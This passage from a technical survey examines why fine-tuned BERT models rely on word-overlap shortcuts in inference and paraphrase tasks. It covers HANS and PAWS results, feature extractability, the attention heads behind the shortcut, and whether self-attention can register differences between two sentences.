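None of the 12 models in the smaller cluster scored above about 16% on those HANS items. Juneja and colleagues conclude that these models treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger cluster are sensitive to syntax. The models in the larger cluster still got about 70% of the misleading overlap items wrong, and they tended to follow the constituent rule, a shortcut that requires some grammar.

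The barriers may also prevent fine-tuning from correcting a model. Juneja and colleagues followed 100 BERT models during fine-tuning on Quora questions and again found two clusters. Some models near the boundary moved toward the better cluster, but those well inside either cluster became more firmly part of it.

Curved paths connect the basins of good and bad models. The loss on MNLI stays nearly constant along these paths, but the models on them do poorly on the HANS overlap items. A run that reaches a low MNLI loss could therefore have ended at many other parameter settings that fit MNLI equally well but rely on the shortcut.

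Two results limit how widely this explanation applies. On PAWS-QQP, the two Quora clusters had average F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.436 and 0.424, a much smaller difference than the one between the MNLI clusters on HANS. RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI did better than BERT models on the HANS overlap items and formed no clear clusters. Separate basins may therefore be specific to BERT's pre-training, and Juneja and colleagues suggest that longer pre-training could remove them.

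### Why overlap wins over grammar

BERT often relies on word overlap even when other rules fit the training data about equally well, and even though it has the information it needs for a better rule. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) cite earlier work that recovered who does what to whom from BERT's vectors with more than 90% accuracy. They propose that which features a fine-tuned model uses depends on how easy each one is to extract after pre-training and how often the training data contradict the easier feature.

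They measured ease of extraction by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to send the correct labels for a list of sentences that both sender and receiver already have. A classifier that predicts the labels well shortens the message, because only the labels it gets wrong or is unsure about need many bits. They trained the classifier on successively larger blocks of data and added up the bits needed to send each new block's labels. A feature the classifier learns quickly has a low MDL, and one it learns slowly has a high MDL, even if it eventually learns both perfectly.

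Let s be a shortcut feature and t the target feature that actually determines the label. Their measure of relative extractability is

MDL(s) / MDL(t),

which is high when the target is easy to extract compared with the shortcut.

Lovering and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial sequences of ten numbers, using a small network without pre-training. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2, while the target feature varied. One target was the presence of the number 1, with an MDL of about 290 bits. Another was whether the first and last numbers matched, with an MDL of about 398,000 bits. They then replaced some of the 200,000 training sequences with counterexamples, which contained the shortcut but not the target.

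Replacing 0.1% of the data was enough to eliminate the errors when the network had to detect the number 1. When it had to detect whether the first and last numbers matched, it kept using the shortcut even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

Pre-trained models followed the same pattern on 20 sets of generated English sentences. The task was to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, and the shortcuts included its length and the presence of certain words. For each set, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of counterexamples at which a model solved the task almost perfectly. The easier the target was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed (rank correlation −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5). When the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, the models learned it without any counterexamples.

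Counterexamples to the overlap rule make up 0.07% of MNLI. The smallest nonzero share in these experiments was slightly larger, 0.1%, and that was enough only when the target was very easy to extract. BERT can probably detect that two sentences contain the same word much more easily than it can compare the word's role in each, so these results would lead us to expect it to learn the shortcut.

The comparison is imperfect because Lovering and colleagues tested single sentences and did not establish that extractability causes the choice. Their training data also had no examples with the target feature but without the shortcut. MNLI has many such examples, since a premise can entail a hypothesis that uses different words. In one pair, the premise has a man bending down to "study" some "jeweled" gears, and the hypothesis has him bending down to "examine" the "decorated" gears. These pairs teach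 a model that entailment does not require full overlap. To reject a role swap, however, the model needs to know that full overlap can occur without entailment, which these pairs do not teach.

The preference for easily extracted features can also appear when models are trained with rewards instead of labelled examples. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies the same measure to GPT-2, an early text-generating model from OpenAI, and reports a similar bias.

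### The attention heads behind the shortcut

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) looked for the parts of a fine-tuned BERT that produce the shortcut, whereas studies of test scores and loss surfaces treat a model as a single unit. Each layer of BERT runs several self-attention operations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own weights. The smaller BERT model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total.

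Bhaskar and colleagues asked whether the shortcut and the better rule come from separate groups of heads that compete during training. This kind of competition explains why some small networks first memorize their training data and later switch abruptly to a general solution. The explanation predicts that a model contains separate subnetworks for the two rules, and that it can shrink to a smaller subnetwork once it generalizes because it no longer needs the parts that memorized examples.

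To find subnetworks, the researchers switched off some of the heads by replacing the output of each with its average over the training data. They kept the model's parameters fixed and searched for a set of heads whose predictions stayed close to those of the full model. They repeated this search with 12 random seeds.

With half of the parts removed, the subnetworks stayed within about 3 points of the full model's accuracy on MNLI but differed widely on HANS. One scored 41.4% on items that swap subject and object and 18.0% on items with an "if" clause, while another scored 19.5% and 50.2%. With 70% removed, the subnetworks almost always followed the shortcuts but still scored about 75% on ordinary pairs. Much of BERT's accuracy on ordinary pairs therefore remains in a small part of the model that fails on HANS.

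The results did not fit the idea of competing subnetworks. Nine heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that followed the shortcuts completely. Twelve subnetworks of the smallest size, with heads chosen at random, would almost certainly have had no head common to all of them. The same nine heads were also in the subnetworks just before the model began to improve on HANS. As it improved, the smallest subnetwork that could match its accuracy on HANS grew instead of shrinking.

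Bhaskar and colleagues call these nine heads the heuristic core. Four of them attend mainly to words that occur in both the premise and the hypothesis, so they appear to detect overlap. Others attend to the previous or next word, or to the marker that separates the two sentences.

Switching off these heads did not eliminate the shortcut. The table shows the results on HANS items where the correct answer is non-entailment.

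| Heads switched off | MNLI (%) | Subject and object swapped (%) | Prepositional phrase (%) | "If" clause (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 |
| One head outside the core, on average | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 |
| The core head with the largest effect on swaps | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 |
| Three core heads together | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 |

The model classified almost every role swap as an entailment without three of its overlap-related heads. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT first learns simple features, then adds other heads that use them to compute something more complex. This makes sense for role swaps, because a model can detect that "doctor" has changed from subject to object only if it first matches the word across the two sentences.

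The full model scored 86.7% on swaps, well above the 66% scored by the best of the 100 earlier runs. Training time may explain the difference. Bhaskar and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary pairs leveled off early, while accuracy on HANS began to rise only after further passes through the data. This suggests that some BERT models can come to rely less on the shortcut if training continues, though Juneja and colleagues found others that settled further into their cluster.

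Longer training does not always solve the problem, however. A BERT model that scored 91.2% on ordinary Quora questions was right on only 14.8% of the non-paraphrases in PAWS-QQP. Eight attention heads appeared in all of the model's subnetworks, and five of them were also in the MNLI core. Switching off the head with the largest effect reduced the model's PAWS-QQP score to 3.3%. The shared heads may mean that BERT already detects repeated words before fine-tuning, but Bhaskar and colleagues did not test this. They found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but warn that models with 7 billion or more parameters may learn differently.

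Other evidence suggests that models can keep an overlap feature without relying on it alone. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that training meant to discourage shortcuts can make features such as lexical overlap easier to extract from a model.

DeRose, Wang and Berger (2020) found that a BERT model fine-tuned for paraphrase identification did not attend only to matching words. When two sentences were not paraphrases, its attention centered on the phrases that distinguished them. They observed this with *Attention Flows*, a tool that traces attention backward from the final classification through all the layers. Their evidence comes from inspecting examples, and attention to a phrase does not prove that the phrase affected the answer. The heuristic core study provides stronger evidence because it changed the model and measured the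 effect.

### Is it wrong to rely on overlap?

Of the Quora pairs with identical words, 80% are paraphrases, so overlap is evidence of equivalence. Researchers often call the link between the two a "spurious correlation", which suggests that a model should ignore overlap. Whether a model is wrong to use this evidence depends on what "spurious" means.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no single feature should give any information about the label. If y is a label with two possible values and xᵢ is any one feature, such as the presence of a word, then

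p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5

should hold for every feature. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. For example, "amazing" appears more often in positive film reviews than in negative ones, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. A model that counts the word as positive has learned about the habits of reviewers instead of how words combine to form meaning.

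Gardner and colleagues also show how a biased selection of examples creates such correlations. Suppose someone collects examples from a balanced source but rejects a share r of those that have a certain feature and the label 0. For every example with the feature and the label 1, only 1 − r examples with the label 0 remain. The chance that an example with the feature has the label 1 is then

1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

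With r = 0.75, this comes to 0.8. On this account, Quora looks as if someone had started with equal numbers of paraphrase and non-paraphrase pairs with identical words, then discarded three-quarters of the non-paraphrases. Collecting more data in the same way would not help, because the proportion would stay at 0.8.

To detect these correlations, they compare the observed share p̂ of a label among n examples with the share p₀ expected by chance:

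z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

They applied the test to each of the 28,000 words in SNLI, with p₀ = 1/3 because SNLI has three labels, and found that many words were significantly linked to a label. The same formula gives z ≈ 58 for the link between full overlap and entailment in MNLI, while a value of about 5 would be significant with their correction for testing 28,000 words.

By this standard, overlap is clearly spurious if it counts as a single feature. Gardner and colleagues mostly tested individual words, and overlap is a relation between two sentences, so their argument does not automatically cover it. They do acknowledge that the choice of features is somewhat arbitrary. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) cites Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) for the view that there is no reason in principle to restrict the idea to single words, since a phrase can work in the same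 way.

Eisenstein objects that almost no real data could meet the condition. He considers simple reviews made up of a subject, a linking verb that may be negated, and an adjective, such as "The pizza wasn't delicious". For none of these parts to reveal the sentiment on its own, reviewers must like every food equally often, and half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews must contain a negation. Larger grammars would add more conditions.

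Eisenstein also separates two properties that the strict definition treats as one. A feature is informative if it helps to predict the label in a given dataset. The label is invariant to a feature if changing the feature leaves the label the same. If most pizza reviews are positive, the word "pizza" is informative, but replacing it with "sushi" does not change whether a review is positive, so the correlation is worth removing. Replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" does change the sentiment, so a model ought to use the adjective. Statistics alone cannot distinguish these cases, and he concludes that researchers have to apply knowledge of the task.

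Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, apply a similar distinction to overlap itself. They ask two questions about a feature and a label:

- *Necessity*: if an example has both the feature and the label, how likely is the label to change when the feature changes?
- *Sufficiency*: if an example has neither, how likely is adding the feature to produce the label?

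The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". Changing a shared word in the hypothesis usually destroys the entailment, as in "The teacher paid the doctor", "The actor liked the doctor" or "The actor paid the guard". The exceptions are replacements that keep the meaning, such as "An actor paid the doctor". Overlap therefore scores high on necessity, but it scores low on sufficiency because many pairs with high overlap are not entailments.

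On this view, a model should use overlap but should not treat it as sufficient evidence that two sentences mean the same thing. Joshi and colleagues still call overlap spurious, because they use the term for any feature that is not sufficient on its own, but they distinguish it from irrelevant features such as the name of a film's director. This fits the heuristic core results, in which BERT needed its overlap-related heads to reject role swaps. BERT's mistake is failing to use word order to detect when overlap is misleading.

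Eisenstein notes that Schwartz and Stanovsky distinguish two meanings of "spurious", features that do not cause the label and features that are unreliable in new settings. He argues that the two usually go together, because correlations without a causal basis are the most likely to change between settings. Word overlap, however, is spurious only in the second sense. Shared words do affect whether two sentences mean the same thing, but how reliably they predict this depends on where the sentences come from. Among pairs with identical words, 20% are non-paraphrases in the original Quora collection, compared with 67% in the swapped Quora pairs that Zhang and colleagues generated.

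How often BERT disregards other evidence also depends on the test. Joshi and colleagues selected pairs from the MNLI development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. A BERT model correctly rejected 82.5% of the non-entailments among these pairs but only 12.9% of those in HANS. The large version of RoBERTa rejected 93.6% and 56.2%, respectively. Joshi and colleagues point out that HANS requires knowledge of constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences beginning with "probably", so a low score on HANS may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar.

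However, BERT's high scores on MNLI do not show that it can recognize role swaps. A hypothesis with 85% overlap contains some words that the premise lacks, and one of those words may reveal the answer. Even among the MNLI training pairs with full overlap, about half of those not labeled as entailment have a negation in the premise that hints at the answer. A role swap such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" has no new words in the hypothesis and no negation in the premise.

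## Can self-attention register a difference between two sentences?

Training data with few counterexamples explains much of BERT's reliance on word overlap, but some researchers also suspect the architecture. Wang and colleagues, who built DABERT, write that the failure "could be caused by the self-attention architecture itself". In their view, self-attention uses context to determine a word's meaning but neglects the contrast between the two sentences. Their experiments test a remedy, an added form of attention based on subtraction, but not whether self-attention causes the failure.

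Xue and colleagues attribute less of the problem to attention. They argue that a model can measure how well two sentences match overall and still ignore small local differences, and that fine-tuning leaves the model unable to generalize to pairs with very similar wording.

Training data can correct this error only if self-attention can represent a difference between two sentences. If it can, the error comes from what training leads the model to compute.

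### Four blocks of attention weights

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another determine how much weight the first token gives the second, and the value is the information that the second token contributes. If the rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, the output is

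A = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V,

where dₖ is the length of a key.

For a single token i, the calculation has three steps. The head computes a score for every token j in the input,

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ.

The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1,

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ).

The output for token i is then the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ.

A cross-encoder receives both sentences as one input, so its attention weights form a square table with four blocks. The rows are the tokens that receive information, and the columns are the tokens that supply it. Here are the blocks for the two flight queries, where sentence A asks about flights to Florida and sentence B about flights from Florida.

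| | Information from sentence A | Information from sentence B |
|---|---|---|
| **Tokens of sentence A** | within A: "Florida" can draw on "to" | across: "Florida" in A can draw on "Florida" in B |
| **Tokens of sentence B** | across: "Florida" in B can draw on "Florida" in A | within B: "Florida" can draw on "from" |

Each query has six words, so an attention head computes 12 × 12 = 144 weights for the pair, leaving aside the special markers BERT adds. Half of these weights connect words in different sentences. BERT's designers intended this. *BERT* (2018), which introduced the model, notes that self-attention over a joined pair includes attention in both directions between the sentences. Zhang, Tang and Lin (2019), in *Explicit Pairwise Word Interaction Modeling Improves Pretrained Transformers*, also stress that any word in the joint input can attend to any other.

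A bi-encoder computes attention only within each sentence, so none of its attention weights connect the two occurrences of "Florida". The claim that self-attention ignores the contrast between sentences is therefore true of a bi-encoder, which compares the sentences only after attention has finished. However, Wang and colleagues modified BERT as a cross-encoder, which does have attention connections between the sentences. For that design, the claim depends on how attention uses those connections.

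### What a cross-encoder could still miss

Three properties of the formula give the claim some support.

Dot products tend to favor matching tokens. If the query and key matrices left the vectors unchanged, two words would score highly when their vectors pointed the same way. Training can produce matrices that favor other relations, but many heads still match similar words. *Out of Order* (2020) examines a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned to judge whether a passage answers a question. Of the model's 144 heads, 15 connected words in the question to similar words in the answer, regardless of the question's word order. About 92% of this matching occurred in the first three layers.

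The output is also an average of values. When "hardware" attends to "hardware" in the other sentence, it receives information about hardware, but that average doesn't directly show whether the match was exact. A later average can dilute a mismatch further. The hardware and software questions have nine words each, so if the token used for classification gave all 18 words equal weight, the two that differ would supply only 11% of the result. Training can shift more weight to the differing words, and the attention maps that DeRose, Wang and Berger inspected centered on distinguishing phrases.

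Third, the weights must add up to 1 even when a word has no counterpart. In "I don't care" and "I care", the word "don't" has nothing to match, but a head must still distribute all its weight among the available words. Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores, so the weights show which word matches best but not how well it matches. For example, scores of 5, 0 and 0 produce the same weights as scores of 1, −4 and −4, with about 0.99 on the best match.

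These properties would prevent a model made only of attention weights from computing a contrast. But each layer of BERT also adds the attention output to the token's original vector and passes the sum through a small network, and these steps are enough to compute one.

### Subtracting one word from another

Suppose that two numbers represent each word. The first indicates that the word refers to a part of a computer system, and the second is positive for physical things and negative for programs:

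hardware = (1, 1), software = (1, −1).

A standard layer can compare the two words in three steps.

1. A head matches "hardware" in one question with "software" in the other. Its query and key matrices use only the first number, which the words share. They also use the signal that BERT adds to each token to show which sentence it belongs to, so that "hardware" does not attend to itself.
2. The head's value and output matrices reverse the sign of the matched vector, so the head returns (−1, 1).
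3. The residual connection, which adds a token's original vector to the attention output, gives (1, 1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 2).

The 0 means that the words agree in the first respect, and the 2 means that they differ in the second. If both questions had contained "hardware", the result would have been (1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (0, 0).

The feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector on its own, can then detect whether anything remains. A simple network of this kind uses the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), and

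ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|.

Adding this up over both numbers gives 2 for hardware and software and 0 for two identical words. BERT uses a smoother function, GELU, but the same sum is still zero only when z is zero.

The attention does not have to be perfect. Suppose the matched word gets a score of 5, the other eight words in the question get 0, and words in the same question get scores so low that they can be ignored. The matched word then has a weight of

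e⁵ / (e⁵ + 8) ≈ 0.95.

If the other eight words contribute nothing in these two dimensions, the remainder is about (0.05, 1.95) for the pair hardware and software, and (0.05, 0.05) for the pair hardware and hardware. These components add up to 2.0 and 0.1, which are still easy to tell apart.

This example also leaves out the rescaling that real layers apply after the addition. Subtraction overwrites the original (1, 1), so the model has to keep a copy elsewhere if later layers use it. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, which leaves room for a copy. The head can instead copy the matched word's vector into spare parts of the vector without reversing its sign, and the feed-forward network can do the subtraction.

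Heads that reverse the sign do arise in training. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one in GPT-2 Small. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

To check that this held beyond a few examples, McDougall and colleagues calculated from the model's weights what the head would do if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, attending to the token put that token among the ten whose scores fell the most. On ordinary web text, the same was true in 78% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token.

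*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also describes copying heads, which do the opposite and raise the score of the token they attend to. The formula allows a head to either raise or lower the score, and training determines which it does. The GPT-2 head shows that ordinary training can produce the component needed to compare sentences by subtraction, but it acts on next-word predictions, so it does not show that BERT compares sentences this way.

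### When the words are the same

Subtraction is harder for the flight queries because every word in one query also appears in the other. We can represent a place name with two numbers, the first for the place and the second for its role in the journey (1 for a destination and −1 for an origin). In the first layer, the vector for "Florida" doesn't include a role yet, so it is (1, 0) in both queries and the difference is (0, 0).

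BERT adds a signal for each word's position, and "Florida" is in a different place in each query. But that difference alone does not establish that the queries differ in meaning, because words can move without changing what a sentence means, as they can in "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia."

The role of "Florida" has to come from the surrounding words. In an early layer, a head that attends to the previous word can add information about "to" or "from" to the vector for "Florida". The two sentences' vectors for "Florida" become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a later layer that subtracts the second from the first gets (0, 2).

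| Word in the first sentence | Matched word in the second | Difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| hardware (1, 1) | hardware (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| hardware (1, 1) | software (1, −1) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Florida, before context (1, 0) | Florida, before context (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Florida as destination (1, 1) | Florida as origin (1, −1) | (0, 2) | 2 |

A head could also match words by role instead of by name. "Florida" would then attend to "New York", the destination in the other query, and the subtraction would show that the places differ. Either kind of match reveals the swap only if the words' vectors already encode their roles.

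The blocks within sentences first add the roles, and the blocks across sentences then compare them. If a model matches words before they carry their roles, every word in a role swap will have an exact match in the other sentence. *Out of Order* found word-matching heads mostly in the first three layers, where such early matching is most likely, but later layers can match the words again.

### Proofs about matching words

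The worked examples use numbers chosen for convenience. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, proved more general results about what attention can match. In their basic task, the input is a list of N whole numbers x₁, …, x_N. For each number xᵢ, the model must output 1 if the list contains some xⱼ such that

xᵢ + xⱼ = 0 (mod M),

which means that the sum is a multiple of M, and 0 if it does not.

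Finding the words that appear in only one of the two sentences is an instance of this task. We can number the words in a vocabulary from 1 to V and represent word x as x in the first sentence and −x in the second. With M = 2V + 1, two entries add up to a multiple of M only if they are the same word in different sentences. In the two questions about engineers, the correct output is 0 for "hardware" and "software" and 1 for every other word.

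Sanford and colleagues proved that a single attention head can solve this task for any input length, using queries and keys with only three numbers each. Their construction places the whole numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock, so that the score of two tokens is

c · cos(2π(xᵢ + xⱼ)/M),

where c is a large constant. The score reaches its maximum, c, only when the two numbers match. On a clock with M = 12, the numbers 5 and 7 match, and the cosine is 1. For 5 and 6, it is 0.87. With c = 100, the scores are 100 and about 87, and softmax gives the near miss almost no weight.

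The construction also handles words that have no counterpart by adding a blank token whose score is always c and whose value is 0, while all other tokens have a value of 1. If a word has no match, the blank takes nearly all the weight, and the output is close to 0. If it has one match, the match and the blank share the weight, and the output is close to 1/2. A feed-forward network can easily separate these results. The weights can therefore add up to 1 without causing a problem if there is a neutral token to absorb them. BERT's input already includes a marker between the sentences that could serve this purpose, though the proof does not show that BERT uses it this way.

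Finding missing words does not help with the flight queries, where every word has a match. A model has to relate at least three things, such as "Florida" in one sentence and both "to" and "Florida" in the other. Sanford and colleagues studied a task of this type, in which the model must find two other numbers that satisfy

xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = 0 (mod M).

They proved that one layer of attention cannot solve it for long inputs unless the layer grows with the input. If H is the number of heads, m the length of their vectors and p the number of bits used to store each number, the layer fails whenever

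m · p · H ≤ cN / log log N

for some fixed constant c and large enough N.

But two layers are enough if two of the three numbers are next to each other. The first layer adds each pair of neighbors, and the second matches the sums against single numbers. The flight queries need a similar order, with one layer combining "to" with "Florida" and a later layer comparing the result with the other sentence. Sanford and colleagues suggest that language models can link a subject, verb and object similarly, by joining two before adding the third.

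They conjecture that even several layers cannot efficiently find triples without such a hint. The limit applies to inputs that are long compared with the size of the layer. For one layer of the smaller BERT, with 12 heads, vectors of 64 numbers and 16 bits per number, m · p · H is 12,288. A typical sentence pair has at most about a hundred tokens, and BERT has 12 layers rather than one, so the theorem gives no reason to expect BERT to fail on role swaps.

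These proofs establish that suitable weights exist. Whether training finds them is a separate question, which requires experiments.

### Which architectures learn from PAWS

PAWS-Wiki, the Wikipedia part of PAWS, is a good test because its training set is large enough to teach a model that word order matters. Zhang and colleagues trained several models on 49,401 of its pairs and tested them on 8,000 others. They classified the models by whether a word's vector can depend on distant words in its own sentence (context) and whether the model compares individual words between the sentences (cross-sentence matching).

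The last column shows the accuracy of models that first trained on a larger collection of 656,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues labeled these pairs automatically, treating every word swap as a non-paraphrase and every back translation as a paraphrase.

| Model | Context | Cross-sentence matching | Accuracy (%) | With extra automatic labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | no | no | 55.8 | 55.6 |
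| Decomposable Attention | no | yes | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | yes | no | 67.2 | 81.9 |
| Decomposable Attention with BiLSTM | yes | yes | 68.6 | 88.8 |
| BiLSTM | yes | no | 71.1 | 80.8 |
| DIIN | yes | yes | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| BERT | yes | yes | 90.4 | 91.9 |

About 44.2% of PAWS-Wiki pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "no" would score about 55.8%. The bag-of-words model did no better than that score. Decomposable Attention, which matches words across sentences without using their context, gained only 1.3 points and lost nearly all of it after training on the extra pairs. As in the first-layer comparison of "Florida" with "Florida", there is no difference for it to detect.

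The cleanest comparison is between the two versions of Decomposable Attention. Zhang and colleagues replaced its fixed word vectors with context-dependent ones from a BiLSTM and kept its matching method. This raised accuracy by 11.5 points, to 68.6%. Adding the extra training pairs widened the gap between the versions to 33 points.

Matching did not help much by itself, but it became useful once the model had both context and enough data. The combined model scored 2.5 points below the BiLSTM alone when trained with only the human-labelled pairs, but 8 points above it with the extra pairs. ESIM is a less reliable guide to the value of matching, because its original design includes word-by-word comparison but Zhang and colleagues classify the version they ran as lacking it.

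Model size and pre-training do not explain the results either. DIIN came within two points of BERT without using a pre-trained language model, and it has only 590,000 parameters, while BERT has more than 100 million. DIIN also correctly classified 280 of 687 pairs that BERT got wrong, so many of BERT's remaining errors are on pairs that can be classified.

BERT reached 90.4% accuracy without subtraction-based attention on pairs that shared nearly all their words, which is strong evidence that standard self-attention can register a contrast. Its improvement on PAWS-QQP after training on similar pairs supports the same conclusion. However, some of BERT's accuracy may come from traces of the software that generated the sentences, such as slightly unnatural phrasing, rather than from comparing roles.

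### Removing attention from the model

If self-attention obscured differences between sentences, a model without it might compare them better. This can be tested with gMLP, a model that Liu, Dai and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Pay Attention to MLPs*. It mixes information between tokens using weights that depend only on the tokens' positions. After training, these weights are the same for every input, so the model cannot adjust them to where a matching word appears.

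After pre-training, gMLP predicted hidden words almost as well as BERT. It was slightly better than BERT at judging whether single sentences were positive or negative (94.2% vs. 93.8%), but worse on MNLI, which requires comparing two sentences (83.7% vs. 85.6%).

Liu, Dai and colleagues then added a single small attention head to each layer. Accuracy on MNLI rose to 85.9%, slightly above BERT, which has 12 heads in each layer. Attention maps showed that the added heads mainly aligned words between the two sentences. Self-attention therefore appears to help with comparison, at least on ordinary pairs. It isn't essential, since a much larger gMLP without attention, with 941 million parameters, scored 87.7%, compared with 87.0% for the larger BERT model. None of these scores are broken down to show accuracy on pairs with misleading overlap.

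### Reading sentences together or separately

A bi-encoder performs measurably worse because it lacks attention between the two sentences. In the comparison by Xue and colleagues, the cross-encoder outperformed the bi-encoder on all ten datasets, by margins ranging from 2.0 points on SciTail, a set of science questions, to 7.4 points on SNLI.

However, a model does not need the cross-sentence blocks in every layer. *DeFormer* (Cao, Trivedi and colleagues, 2020) removed them from the first nine of BERT's 12 layers to make it faster, so the model encodes the sentences separately in those layers and processes them together in the last three. As the number of separate layers increased, accuracy fell slowly at first, then sharply once the separation reached the layers closest to the output.

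Zhang, Tang and Lin encoded the sentences with BERT, either jointly or separately, and in both cases added a module that compares every word vector in one sentence with every word vector in the other. The table shows how much worse separate encoding performed in each experiment.

| How the separate version works | Test | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector per sentence, compared at the end | average of ten datasets | 85.8 | 80.4 |
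| Nine separate layers, then three joint layers | MNLI | 84.4 | 82.6 |
| Nine separate layers, then three joint layers | Quora questions | 90.5 | 90.3 |
| Separate encoding, then word-by-word comparison | STS-B (sentence similarity) | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Separate encoding, then word-by-word comparison | SICK (sentence similarity) | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| Separate encoding, then word-by-word comparison | TrecQA (ranking answers) | 83.7 | 69.2 |

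On Quora questions and the two similarity tests, comparing words late recovered almost all the benefit of reading the two sentences together. This fits the analysis of the flight queries, in which a model can work out each word's role separately and compare the roles afterward. TrecQA was an exception, perhaps because a question and its answer often use different words, so a model may need the question to decide which parts of a candidate answer matter. Zhang, Tang and Lin did not test this explanation.

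The model in *Pair-Level Supervised Contrastive Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2022) also compares the two sentences late, applying attention between them after encoding them with BERT. Removing that attention lowered accuracy on SNLI from 91.9% to 90.3%.

Reading two sentences together does not always work better than encoding them separately. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) compares cross-encoders with bi-encoders built on the same base models, using German and English questionnaire items. With MiniLM, a small language model, the bi-encoder did substantially better in both languages. With ModernBERT, a successor to BERT, the bi-encoder did better on the English items. Having the cross-sentence blocks therefore does not guarantee that a model has learned to use them well.

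Most of these datasets contain few role swaps. Fedorova and Musatow (2024), in *Cross-lingual paraphrase identification*, tested a bi-encoder on PAWS-X, which contains translated PAWS-Wiki pairs. They trained LaBSE, a multilingual model, to move the vectors of paraphrases together and those of misleading pairs apart. It reached 78.3% on pairs within the same language, while a multilingual BERT cross-encoder averaged 87.2%. The base models differ, so joint reading does not account for the whole gap of about nine points. But LaBSE has 471 million parameters and multilingual BERT has 177 million, so LaBSE's size cannot explain why it did worse.

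The 78.3% result also shows that a bi-encoder can learn to recognize many role swaps, even though its attention never connects the two sentences. The vectors must contain enough information about who did what for the later comparison to detect a difference.

Without training on sentence pairs that have similar wording but different meanings, bi-encoders usually fail to register the difference in a way that a comparison of their sentence vectors can use. In *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders*, Peng, Weir and Weeds (2022) tested bi-encoders on PAWS-Wiki without fine-tuning them on it. BERT scored 56.75% and Sentence-BERT 60.63%, even with a similarity cutoff chosen on other PAWS-Wiki pairs. With a cutoff chosen to give the best F1 score, BERT rejected only 0.09% of the non-paraphrases.

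Peng and colleagues trace part of the problem to context, which supports a weaker version of the claim about attention. They compare "Harris announced on twitter that he will quit" with the same sentence about James. The words around "Harris announced" and "James announced" are identical, so the two phrases have very similar contextual vectors, even though changing the name changes the meaning of the whole sentence.

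To test this, they split each sentence into short phrases around its verbs and matched the phrases between the sentences. They compared the matched phrases using vectors computed from the full sentences, then kept the same matches and encoded each phrase on its own. For Sentence-BERT, this change raised the share of non-paraphrases rejected on PAWS-Wiki from 29.5% to 64.4% and the F1 score from 62.5 to 66.6.

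Shared context can have this effect on the vectors for hardware and software, (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. If the surrounding words add (3, 0) to both, the vectors become (4, 1) and (4, −1), and their cosine rises to 15/17 ≈ 0.88. Subtracting one from the other still gives (0, 2), so the difference remains, but the cosine gives it much less weight than subtraction would.

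## Does building a difference signal into attention help?

Ordinary attention can subtract one word's vector from another's, but only if training produces the right weights. Some researchers have instead built the subtraction into the model. Three of their models target pairs with similar wording but different meanings: DABERT (2022), DPM-Net (2023) and Comateformer (2024). Each adds between one and two points to BERT's average score on ordinary sentence pairs. Whether subtraction produces the gain is much less certain, because the printed formulas do not always measure how two words differ, and the experiments leave out the most informative comparison. Di Liang co-authored all three papers, so their results do not independently confirm one another.

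### Earlier models that represented differences

*Sentence Similarity Learning by Lexical Decomposition and Composition* (Wang, Mi and Ittycheriah, 2016) splits each word's vector into a part that the other sentence covers and a part that it does not. In one of the paper's examples, "sockeye" means red salmon, so if the other sentence has only "salmon", the match is partial and "red" is left over.

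For a word with vector s, their model first builds a vector ŝ from the most similar words in the other sentence. It then computes

s⁺ = (s · ŝ / ŝ · ŝ) ŝ and s⁻ = s − s⁺.

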